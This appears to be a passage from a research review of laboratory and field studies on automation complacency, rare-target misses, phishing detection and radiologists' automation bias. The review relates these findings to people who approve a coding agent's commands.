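A routine that fails every five minutes is a poor model of a good coding agent. Even when a system is right 95% of the time, its users still see frequent failures. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) asked 96 people to watch several automated displays whose reliability was 70%, 85% or 95%. If failures fall at random, a system with 95% reliability has only about an 8% chance of getting fifty items right in a row, so most of its users won't see the long run of correct output that a developer can see in an afternoon.

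In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and had to notice a single automation failure over three sessions. The more reliable the system was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Monitoring also got worse with experience, and it was worst on the displays that demanded the most thought. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to cover the same two studies and adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were poorer monitors.

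That last result is in tension with the earlier finding by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that people with high complacency scores caught more failures, perhaps because the two studies measured attitudes differently. The effect of experience is more informative. Tiredness should mostly lift between sessions, so tiredness alone is unlikely to explain a decline that continues over three sessions. The decline could still reflect boredom with the task.

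In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman placed one failure either early or late in a session. People who had other tasks to do missed the late failure more often than the early one. Tiredness could also explain this result, since they had been working longer by then.

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest figures for a system that is almost always right. Seventy-three people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made just two mistakes, missing one target and reporting another that was not there. Only 34% of participants noticed the missed target, while 67% noticed the false report. Trust fell among people who noticed the mistakes and rose among those who did not.

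The two percentages also fit the distinction between omission and commission errors. A false report appears on the screen, where a person can examine it, but nothing draws attention to a target that the system missed. But each percentage comes from a single event, and one of the two may have been harder to see. There was no comparison group that saw the same events without the preceding correct output, so nobody can say how many of the 66% who missed the target did so because of that output.

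#### Why the first failure differs from the rest

People often miss the first failure of a system that has worked perfectly and then do better on later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Merlo and colleagues reported this improvement in 2000. The likely reason is that a person who has caught one failure knows that the system can fail, and perhaps what a failure looks like.

The effect can badly distort an experiment with many planted errors. Suppose people catch 40% of first failures but 80% of later ones. With ten failures per person, the average catch rate is 76%. Reporting only that average hides the 40% figure, which matters most for a user who will meet one serious failure in a year. Later experiments with AI advice commonly plant many errors per person because this is an inexpensive way to get a stable estimate, so they measure reviewers whom earlier errors have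 already warned. Measuring how unwarned people behave requires a design with a single failure per person.

That design gives imprecise estimates because each participant contributes only one yes or no. The 34% in the experiment by Sibley and colleagues has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. An experimenter needs about 95 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between catch rates of 60% and 40%. Giving each person ten failures would greatly reduce that number, but it would also change the question being studied.

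It is uncertain how long an automation failure keeps people alert. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study from December 2025, trust dropped after the automation's first failure. Trust was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising over the next measurements. The study measured trust through ratings from 20 people, and those ratings can recover before people start watching the road less. Still, the results give little reason to think that a single failure keeps a person alert for hours.

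#### Expecting a failure

A long run of correct output changes how reliable people expect automation to be, and experimenters can also change that expectation through instructions. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, using a simulation of air traffic control in which the automation detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft and failed exactly once. The instructions kept expected reliability constant for some participants and varied it during the task for others. More people caught the failure when it came while expected reliability was low.

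The automation performed equally well in every condition before the failure, so the difference between conditions came only from what people believed about it. This counts against any theory in which people learn to check less only from a system's record. The record also mattered, because trust rose with time on the task even though the instructions had already told people what to expect.

Bowden and colleagues also looked for signs that people used the attention they saved on other tasks. Participants with automation reported less workload and felt less engaged, but they did no better on the tasks that remained manual. Skitka's students also steered no better with the aid. If people had moved their attention to where it was more useful, they should have improved at something, but the two experiments found no such improvement on the tasks they measured.

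#### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined how people accept a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an aid that identified faults. After a period of correct diagnoses, the aid named the wrong fault, although participants could check the correct information. Some followed the aid because they had not checked everything they needed to. Others looked at the contradicting information but discounted it, and some looked at it without taking it in.

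An approval log would record these three different problems identically. Manzey and colleagues also found that the aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than its successes did, which is consistent with the sharp falls in trust that Lee and Moray recorded in their simulated plant.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared automated aids in a simulated military command task. Some aids only organised information, while others recommended a decision, and each was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended a decision, particularly at 80% reliability. The aids were wrong in at least about one trial in five, so the study did not test how people respond to a first failure. It does show that greater reliability can make the remaining mistakes more harmful even when mistakes are common.

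### The size of the effect across studies

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses problems or gives warnings. People did better with an imperfect aid than with no aid when the aid was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse when it was right less often. Performance followed the aid's reliability more closely under high workload, presumably because busy people depend on the aid more.

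An agent whose commands are 98% sound is far above that threshold, so by this measure people should use it. But the threshold concerns performance over all items, most of which the aid gets right. The aid in Skitka's experiment was also well above the threshold, and students using it caught far fewer of the events it missed than students working without it.

In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the system takes over, from gathering information to carrying out an action. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were greatest once a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as a coding agent does when it composes a command and waits for approval.

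Neither meta-analysis estimates how quickly the catch rate falls as a run without failures gets longer. Laboratory studies fairly consistently find that it falls, but the size of the drop for people monitoring gauges can't be assumed to hold for people reviewing shell commands. The catch rates of 33%, 59% and 34% come from different tasks with different failures, so their average would be meaningless.

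The trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues describe is also in doubt outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found little evidence of it among licensed nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators. The operators' awareness of the situation even seemed to improve with more automation. If experts on realistic equipment are immune to the trade-off, much of this literature describes how students behave while learning an unfamiliar task.

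Wickens and colleagues answered that the study was too small for a null result to be strong evidence. They also questioned how it measured awareness. After a scenario ended, operators judged which plant readings had been important, which a person can do well without having known what the readings were at the moment of failure. The operators themselves reported that they worked less well with the more automated systems and felt more out of touch with the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are still informative, and they suspect that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small.

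Wickens has the stronger argument about measurement, but it leaves the question about experts open. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that experienced air traffic controllers were more likely to detect a conflict by hand than when they had an aid that missed it. The findings on these controllers and the airline pilots make it unlikely that experts are fully immune, but they don't show that experts are affected as much as students.

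### Low stakes, random failures and a standard for checking

A student who misses a failure in a simulator loses nothing, so under the checking-cost rule they should hardly check. These experiments may therefore understate how much people check when a mistake would lose them a week's work. The short sessions probably bias the results in the other direction, because most participants had used the automation for an hour or two, while a developer may have used an agent every day for months.

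Moray and Inagaki's objection to the word "complacency" applies to these experiments too. Alberdi (2009) objects similarly to "over-reliance", which suggests that people trust a computer too much, although several other mechanisms could make them miss the same event. Organisations that accept the word tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

Skitka's experiment is less open to this objection than most. The students without the aid had the same displays and steering task and noticed nearly all of the six events, so the students with the aid evidently had time to notice them too. The experiment counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing an event, which inflates both groups' scores but cannot easily explain a difference of 38 percentage points. It shows that people with the aid could have caught more events, but because it does not account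 for the effort of closer monitoring, it leaves open whether the extra catches would have been worth it.

How experimenters schedule failures may matter more for coding agents than any of this. In most of these simulations, failures come at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but can't predict when. People who use a real system for months learn which tasks it does poorly and can focus their attention on those. Bowden and colleagues gave participants similar knowledge by telling them that reliability would be low for a while, and more of them caught the failure. Experiments with random failures remove that knowledge, so they may underestimate how well experienced users monitor automation.

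## Experiments on rare targets and phishing emails

In the flight simulations, people had to find faults that a machine had missed. Vision researchers have studied the effect of rarity without such a machine. They show people a long series of pictures, ask whether each one contains a certain kind of object, and vary how many of the pictures contain it.

The best-known experiment on rare targets is *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools among other everyday objects, in displays somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect, and it can occur without an automated aid or anything labelled "AI", since the experiment used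 neither. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, published in 2025, lists later demonstrations with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and X-rayed bags.

### Stopping early, judging strictly or pressing the wrong key

A person can miss a rare tool because they gave up before looking at it, or because they looked at it and were not convinced. They may also have answered "absent" so many times that they pressed the key again an instant before seeing the tool. Fleck and Mitroff tested this last possibility in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They gave 20 young adults 1,400 displays each and let half the participants press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

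| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections | False alarms, no correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% | 0.06% |

People with the extra key corrected well over half of their misses on the rarest tools. Those without it slowed down just after missing one, even though nobody had told them about the mistake, so they evidently often knew they had made it.

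Fleck and Mitroff tested only ten people per group, too few to establish their conclusion that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. The corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rare, and an experiment this small could easily fail to confirm a real increase of that size. The targets also made mistakes easier to correct, because a hammer among toys and birds is unmistakable once seen, even if a person recognises it a moment late. They may never recognise a knife lying edge-on in a packed suitcase. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct themselves in a simulated baggage search in 2009, people still missed many of the rare targets.

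Speed matters too. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per display on average. Airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag, but radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so they are unlikely to press a key too hastily. A developer can approve a command in a second or two and may well realise what the path means just after the deletion has run.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, propose that prevalence changes two separate things: how much evidence people need before calling an object a target, and how long they search before giving up. In their experiment, both changed with prevalence, while sensitivity stayed the same. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the same paper's finding that when 98% of simulated bags contained a target,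 people raised more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster. This counts against the idea that people simply get hasty with whichever answer they give most often.

Fleck and Mitroff's figures closely fit a change of criterion. For the people without a correction key, sensitivity (*d′*), calculated with the usual formula, is 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while the criterion (*c*) rises from 0.6 to 1.4. However, the false-alarm rate at 2% prevalence is based on only about six false alarms among ten people. Mistaken keypresses could also produce much the same pattern, because people get used to pressing "absent" when tools are rare but not when they are common.

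Eye-tracking suggests that most misses of rare targets happen because the observer stops searching before looking at the target, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Making people slow down does not seem to fix this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to weaken the effect of rarity, and neither forcing slower answers nor having two people search together raised the catch rate.

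Extra search time does little to help someone whose mind is wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, many misses do not reflect a decision about how much checking is worthwhile. The mechanism remains in dispute and may differ between tasks. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the explanation for searches of moving displays.

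### Airport screeners and the rarest items

Wolfe and colleagues repeated their experiment in 2007 with guns and knives in simulated X-rays of baggage. People missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did, mainly because they became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

Trained screeners behave similarly. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an experiment in which 71 professionals examined X-ray images in two one-hour sessions. One bag in eight contained a threat in one session, and half did in the other. When threats were common, screeners caught more of them and also flagged more harmless bags.

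Buser's team told the screeners how common threats would be, but the effect still took about 20 minutes to develop fully. This fits learning from experience better than immediate adjustment to a known error rate. It also complicates the finding by Bowden and colleagues that expectations set by instructions changed how participants monitored automation. People may not act on a stated error rate until they have seen it for themselves.

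The screeners' results also expose a weakness in the standard formula for *d′*. It showed better sensitivity when threats were rare, and it is hard to believe that people became both faster and more perceptive because there was less to find. The formula assumes that good and bad items vary equally in how suspicious they look. Buser's estimate is that bags with threats vary about one and a half times as much as bags without them. A measure that allows for this is

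*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(catch rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *s* is the spread of the good items divided by the spread of the bad ones, here 0.65. When *s* is 1, the formula gives *d′* again. Buser estimated *s* by comparing the two sessions, which takes for granted that sensitivity was the same in both, though other X-ray studies arrived at similar values. The choice matters. If 0.65 also applied to Fleck and Mitroff's displays, the constant sensitivity calculated above would become a fall of about a tenth between the highest and lowest prevalence. A study of approval prompts could similarly mistake a stricter criterion for a sharper eye, or overlook a real loss of sensitivity.

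A particular fault can be rare even when faults in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from an airport-security game. Players searched for 78 prohibited items, 30 of which appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those 30 only 27% of the time, but found items that appeared in more than 1% of bags 92% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, and some of those items may have been harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole 65-point gap. Still, a reviewer who regularly finds sloppy code in an agent's work may be poorly prepared to notice the agent's first deletion outside the project folder.

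#### When rarity makes people less strict

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People then became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when they got no feedback, but the same people became less willing when they were told after each answer whether they had been right.

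Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. With feedback, people notice their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when blue dots are rare, so they become stricter about answering "blue". Without feedback, they notice only that they rarely answer "blue", and they compensate by answering it more often. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave the same result, except that people who had just finished the version with feedback stayed strict when the feedback stopped.

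A developer reviewing commands notices wrong refusals sooner than wrong approvals, which should push the developer towards approval if Lyu and colleagues are right. Removing that feedback might not help much, though. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received no feedback and still missed far more tools when tools were rare, perhaps because a tool among other objects is easier to overlook than a single dot. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines the role of feedback in such searches, so vision researchers have not yet settled the matter.

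### Rare attacks in an inbox

A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to obtain passwords or other private information. It resembles a harmful command more closely than a hidden hammer does, because the reader can see the message and has to judge whether it is what it seems.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the prevalence effect in simulated clerical work with emails containing sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically, dropping by roughly the same amount each time the attack rate fell by a given factor, such as four. Visual search follows a similar curve. A logarithmic line through Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates at 50% and 2% prevalence predicts a miss rate of about 20% at the level in between, and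 they found 19%.

Sawyer and Hancock call the practical consequence a "prevalence paradox". The more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely people are to miss any that remain. They also consider whether an attacker could create this condition deliberately, to exploit the human operator's expectations instead of a weakness in the software.

The paradox concerns the share of attacks that people miss, and the number they miss can still fall as attacks become rarer. At the miss rates from the 2005 search experiment, people reviewing 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 targets at 1% prevalence. A filter that reduced prevalence this much would be well worth having. But a manager who had tested reviewers at 50% prevalence and assumed their 7% miss rate would stay the same would predict 0.7 misses per 1,000 items, less than a quarter of the actual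 3. Real filters also remove the obvious attacks first, so the remaining ones are harder to recognise as well as rarer.

At the 1% rate, Sawyer and Hancock's participants faced only three attacks each. Someone who catches half of all attacks on average has a one-in-eight chance of missing all three, so three attacks are too few to measure an individual's detection rate reliably. Participants at the 20% rate faced 60, which gave them far more chances to learn what an attack looked like.

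Later experiments give less clear results. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded that low phishing prevalence and a heavy email load can both influence how people classify messages. But their participants were overconfident about detecting phishing and performed close to chance in every experiment, so making them more suspicious would mostly have produced false alarms. People in the search experiments, by contrast, could distinguish targets very well and mainly changed their criterion.

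Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the earlier findings with real emails and a larger set of messages. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and sensitivity, criterion and miss rate did not differ significantly between the groups. Each person saw so few attacks that this null result is weak evidence unless many people took part. Still, Wei's messages were more realistic, and the effect is much less certain for email than for visual search.

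Other laboratory tests make phishing too common to show the effect of rarity. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* (Nasser, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), 50 students assessed 45 phishing and 45 legitimate emails while also routing trains on a second screen. Adding trains did not make them worse at recognising phishing. The attention account predicts that it would, but the students worked through the emails at their own pace and could slow down when busy. Because half the emails were phishing, they were also unlikely to forget what they were looking for.

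### Simulated phishing at work

Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and record who falls for them. These emails are planted errors in real work, and they are rare. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations who received over 13,000 simulated attacks in a year. That is about ten per person, and an office worker may get more legitimate messages than that in a single morning.

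Training people to recognise phishing emails has a small effect in the most careful evidence. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* summarises a large controlled trial in which training embedded in the simulated attacks reduced failure rates by an average of 1.7 percentage points and the odds of failing by about 10%. Employees who had completed their regular training within the past 30 days did no better than those who were more than a year overdue. Between 37% and 51% of the training sessions lasted zero seconds, so many employees had hardly taken part. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* is more favourable to continuous training, but it relies on correlation and regression models, which are weaker evidence of cause than a controlled comparison.

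In the same trial, failure rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the message. This 29-point range is much larger than the benefit of training. A single catch rate therefore means little unless we know how difficult the planted errors were, since a manager could make the same staff look careful or careless by choosing different messages.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to account for this difficulty. A rater counts the visible warning signs in a message, then judges how closely its premise fits the recipient's work. In workplace exercises, NIST researchers had found that people were more likely to believe a message when it matched what they normally did. The same email might look absurd to an engineer and routine to an accountant, even though both see the same warning signs.

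The scale's ratings matched click rates closely at one university, but *Different Seas Different Phishes* (Braun, 2025), a study across several industries, found that they did not significantly predict dangerous interactions. Some scenarios led to far more of these interactions than others, and susceptibility varied between economic sectors and between departments of the same company. Perhaps one difficulty rating cannot serve a whole workforce. If a message fits the work of a tenth of the staff, an average rating hides the difference between the people at risk and those who would never believe it.

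Click rates also leave out false alarms, so a lower rate after training could mean better judgement or greater reluctance to open mail. Some employees who did not click may never have seen the message, whereas an approval prompt requires an answer.

### Whether legitimate mail does more than make attacks rare

Sawyer and Hancock's experiment cannot show whether seeing legitimate emails makes people less vigilant apart from the effect of attacks being rare, because participants who received fewer attacks also saw longer runs of legitimate emails between them. On average, about four legitimate emails came between attacks at the 20% rate, and about 99 at the 1% rate.

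When Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered target prevalence within a search session, people's criterion for reporting a target shifted with it, so they were responding to what they had seen recently as well as to the session as a whole. Buser's screeners knew the target rate in advance and still needed time to adapt to it. A recent run without targets therefore appears to affect at least how soon people expect the next one. These experiments cannot show whether it also builds trust in whoever supplies the items, because the pictures of toys and birds did not come from a sender people could trust.

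Legitimate work can also make a particular attack more plausible. After an agent has harmlessly deleted temporary files a dozen times, a developer expects another deletion. This effect would not depend on harmful commands being rare, but it would apply only to harmful commands related to the recent work. The NIST findings support the idea only indirectly, because they concern how well a message fits a person's job, not how closely it resembles the messages before it.

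An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the number of attacks and the length of the clean runs the same for everyone. Half the participants would see good items that resembled the attack, and the rest would see good items of other kinds. If only the first group became more compliant, resemblance would be responsible. If compliance rose equally in both groups over time, the clean run or tiredness would be the more likely cause.

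### Radiologists and a list with half the cancers

Breast-cancer screening provides evidence from experts who examine real images, few of which show cancer. Medical researchers call the catch rate "sensitivity", which means something else in signal detection theory, so this report uses "catch rate" for their figures too.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

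Those seven cancers were visible. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but with only 50 healthy cases, the difference may be due to chance. These figures give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation. Less thorough searching in the clinic would also produce this pattern.

Other medical experiments have not found the effect. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory, though their later analysis found that it changed how confident readers were. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, but the task was relatively easy. Rarity may influence people only when a task involves some difficulty or doubt.

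Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, varied both cancer prevalence and the use of an AI aid. They took 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original radiologists had read them among the general screening population, where cancer is rare. Three other radiologists then read them as a single list, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Nobody told them that half the women had cancer. In each case, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and two then discussed any that either had flagged. The table gives the results after that discussion, with *d′* and *c* calculated from the published counts.

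| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| List with half cancers, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| List with half cancers, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and unconsciously became more willing to recall women for further tests. The criterion did move in that direction, but the study radiologists were also worse than the original ones at telling cancer from healthy tissue. *d′* fell by almost half, and a change of criterion alone would have left it unchanged.

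The original radiologists knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms a woman had reported, but the study radiologists did not. The study radiologists also could not see earlier mammograms. The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap may reflect individual habits.

The laboratory study also had no real patients waiting for results. In a clinic, recalling a healthy woman causes worry and further tests. A false alarm in a study has no such consequences, so a radiologist is freer to recall anyone who looks doubtful. This would raise the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together even if prevalence had no effect. Evans and colleagues argue that lower stakes cannot explain better performance in a laboratory, because radiologists should try harder when patients are real, but they overlook this difference in the consequences of false alarms. Rarity may well account for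 some of the rise from 61% to 81%, but the study cannot show how much.

The comparison with and without AI is cleaner, since the same three radiologists read the same mammograms, though always without AI first. The AI was a commercial product, and an earlier study had set its threshold to match the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. On its own, it caught 69% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the healthy women. With its advice, the radiologists moved towards those rates. They found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found, and their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

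Whether this change was for the worse depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. On the study's list, the radiologists missed 23 more cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so the AI did net harm if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as a needless recall. If the same rates held where 0.5% of women have cancer, AI would spare more than 600 healthy women a recall for each additional cancer missed. But the rates would probably change. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to catch a smaller share of cancers on a list that AI has sorted as low-risk, which would be an example of Sawyer and Hancock's paradox.

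## Experiments giving professionals wrong AI advice

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested radiologists using a commercial AI's actual output, including its errors. Other researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide how to follow up on a finding. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as the suggestion of a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

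| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Weighted by group size, these figures give a catch rate of about 27%. That slightly understates how often the radiologists rejected the suggestion, since they could reject it and still choose another wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists were also misled the most when the suggested category was more serious than the correct one.

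Nobody read mammograms without suggestions, so the gap of up to 60 points between the last two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would rate half the mammograms correctly, each effect would account for about 30 points.

The experiment also can't show what the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, because every radiologist saw them. No group started with mixed suggestions or went straight to the forty, so the radiologists might have followed the wrong advice just as often without the first ten. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the ten as a way of establishing the system's credibility. Statistically, they were weak evidence of its accuracy, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time gets ten in a row right about 6% of the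 time.

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, the radiologists' average reading time fell over the session among both inexperienced and experienced readers. They may have been checking less, or just getting used to unfamiliar software.

### The same scans with and without AI

Having the same people read the same images twice easily supplies the missing baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with a commercial AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a normal blood vessel. Before the first session, the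 researchers showed the radiologists five examples in which the AI was right, partly to build trust.

Nine radiologists each judged the vessels in ten false findings with and without the AI, giving 90 judgements in each condition. They were certain there was no aneurysm in 56 judgements without the AI and in 40 with it. Most of the judgements that became more suspicious concerned vessels that the same radiologist had confidently dismissed when reading alone, so the AI's influence was not limited to doubtful cases.

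The AI also helped the radiologists find 97% of the aneurysms, up from 88%, and read scans about a quarter faster, while the share of patients they wrongly flagged stayed the same overall. A hospital could reasonably accept some unnecessary follow-up scans in return, but Kim and colleagues warn that because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, even a very accurate system can produce more false findings than true ones.

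Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even where they doubted that there was an aneurysm. They had judged the image correctly but needed little suspicion to order another test, because contradicting the AI and being wrong could have worse consequences for them than an unnecessary scan. An observer who saw only their decisions would have wrongly concluded that they believed the AI.

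Kim and colleagues tested false findings, but an AI can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, with the prompts, readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

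This result closely resembles Skitka's simulator experiment, in which an aid that gave no alert reduced the share of events students noticed by 38 percentage points. Both experiments compare the same events with and without an aid, so the difficulty of the events cannot explain the drop. The eye movements also show that the screening readers missed cancers partly because they looked at them less. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI errors.

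### Why experience helps

In the aneurysm study, the AI's false findings mainly affected the beginners. The three radiologists with a year or less of brain-imaging experience confidently dismissed 19 of 30 false findings when they read alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. For the three board-certified general radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for the three specialists it stayed at 19. The AI also helped the beginners most, raising the share of aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

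This may be because experts are more vigilant, or because they find the error easier to see. The second explanation gets some support from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that was either about right or badly wrong. Every case had both versions, and each trainee saw one version of each case.

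| | Correct management, right estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate | Median confidence in a right estimate | Median confidence in a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees | 77% | 45% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Advanced trainees | 91% | 89% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Advanced trainees gave the wrong estimates the lowest possible confidence rating, so they evidently knew that something was wrong. Early-stage trainees could barely tell the wrong estimates from the right ones. In signal detection terms, the advanced trainees had greater sensitivity, and urging early-stage trainees to be careful would not have given them the same knowledge. Even when the estimate was correct, early-stage trainees put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group.

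The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, which made them easier to catch. A smaller error might have fooled the advanced trainees as well. They also read written findings, so someone had already spotted the abnormality on the scan. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study had to interpret the images themselves, and they did not give the correct category in more than half the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

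Experienced professionals may also lose skill as they use AI. Sánchez recounts a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI entered routine use and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is an early warning at best.

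### Errors among correct drafts

Radiology experiments mostly attach one suggestion to one image. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a study closer to reviewing a queue of AI-written work. They gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 messages from imaginary patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Fourteen drafts were sound and four contained planted errors.

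Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed messages. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two thirds of the four errors in the AI's drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

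According to the editing records, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft exactly as the AI had written it. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the message but left the error in place. These doctors had engaged with the draft rather than approving it unread. They may have been improving its tone, or they may have read the dangerous sentence and found it plausible.

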